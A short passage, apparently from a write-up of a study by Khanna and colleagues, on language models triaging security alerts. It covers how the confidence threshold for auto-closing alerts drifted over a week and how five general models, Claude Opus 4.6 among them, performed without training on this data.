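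The system was 82.6% accurate. Analysts had said they would let it close alerts automatically if 98% of those it closed were benign, and the threshold met that target exactly on the two weeks of data used to set it. In the following week, only 90.8% were benign, so about 92 of every 1,000 automatically closed alerts would have been malicious instead of 20. A simpler language model that gave verdicts without reasoning lost only 0.6 points of precision, but it could close far fewer benign alerts at that level of confidence.

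The change from one week to the next was enough to make the calibration inaccurate, so Khanna and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly. They split the data by time and report no results for customers left out of training, so the loss at a new company is unknown.

They also tested five general models that had no training on these alerts, which is closer to a transfer test. The models' accuracy on 1,000 alerts ranged from 55% to 67%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Based on the published figures, about 61% of the alerts were malicious, so labelling every alert malicious would have been more accurate than at least one of the five models. Opus correctly identified 97% of the benign alerts but only 47% of the malicious ones. Stronger models have appeared since, but a better model would still have to infer what this team considers malicious.
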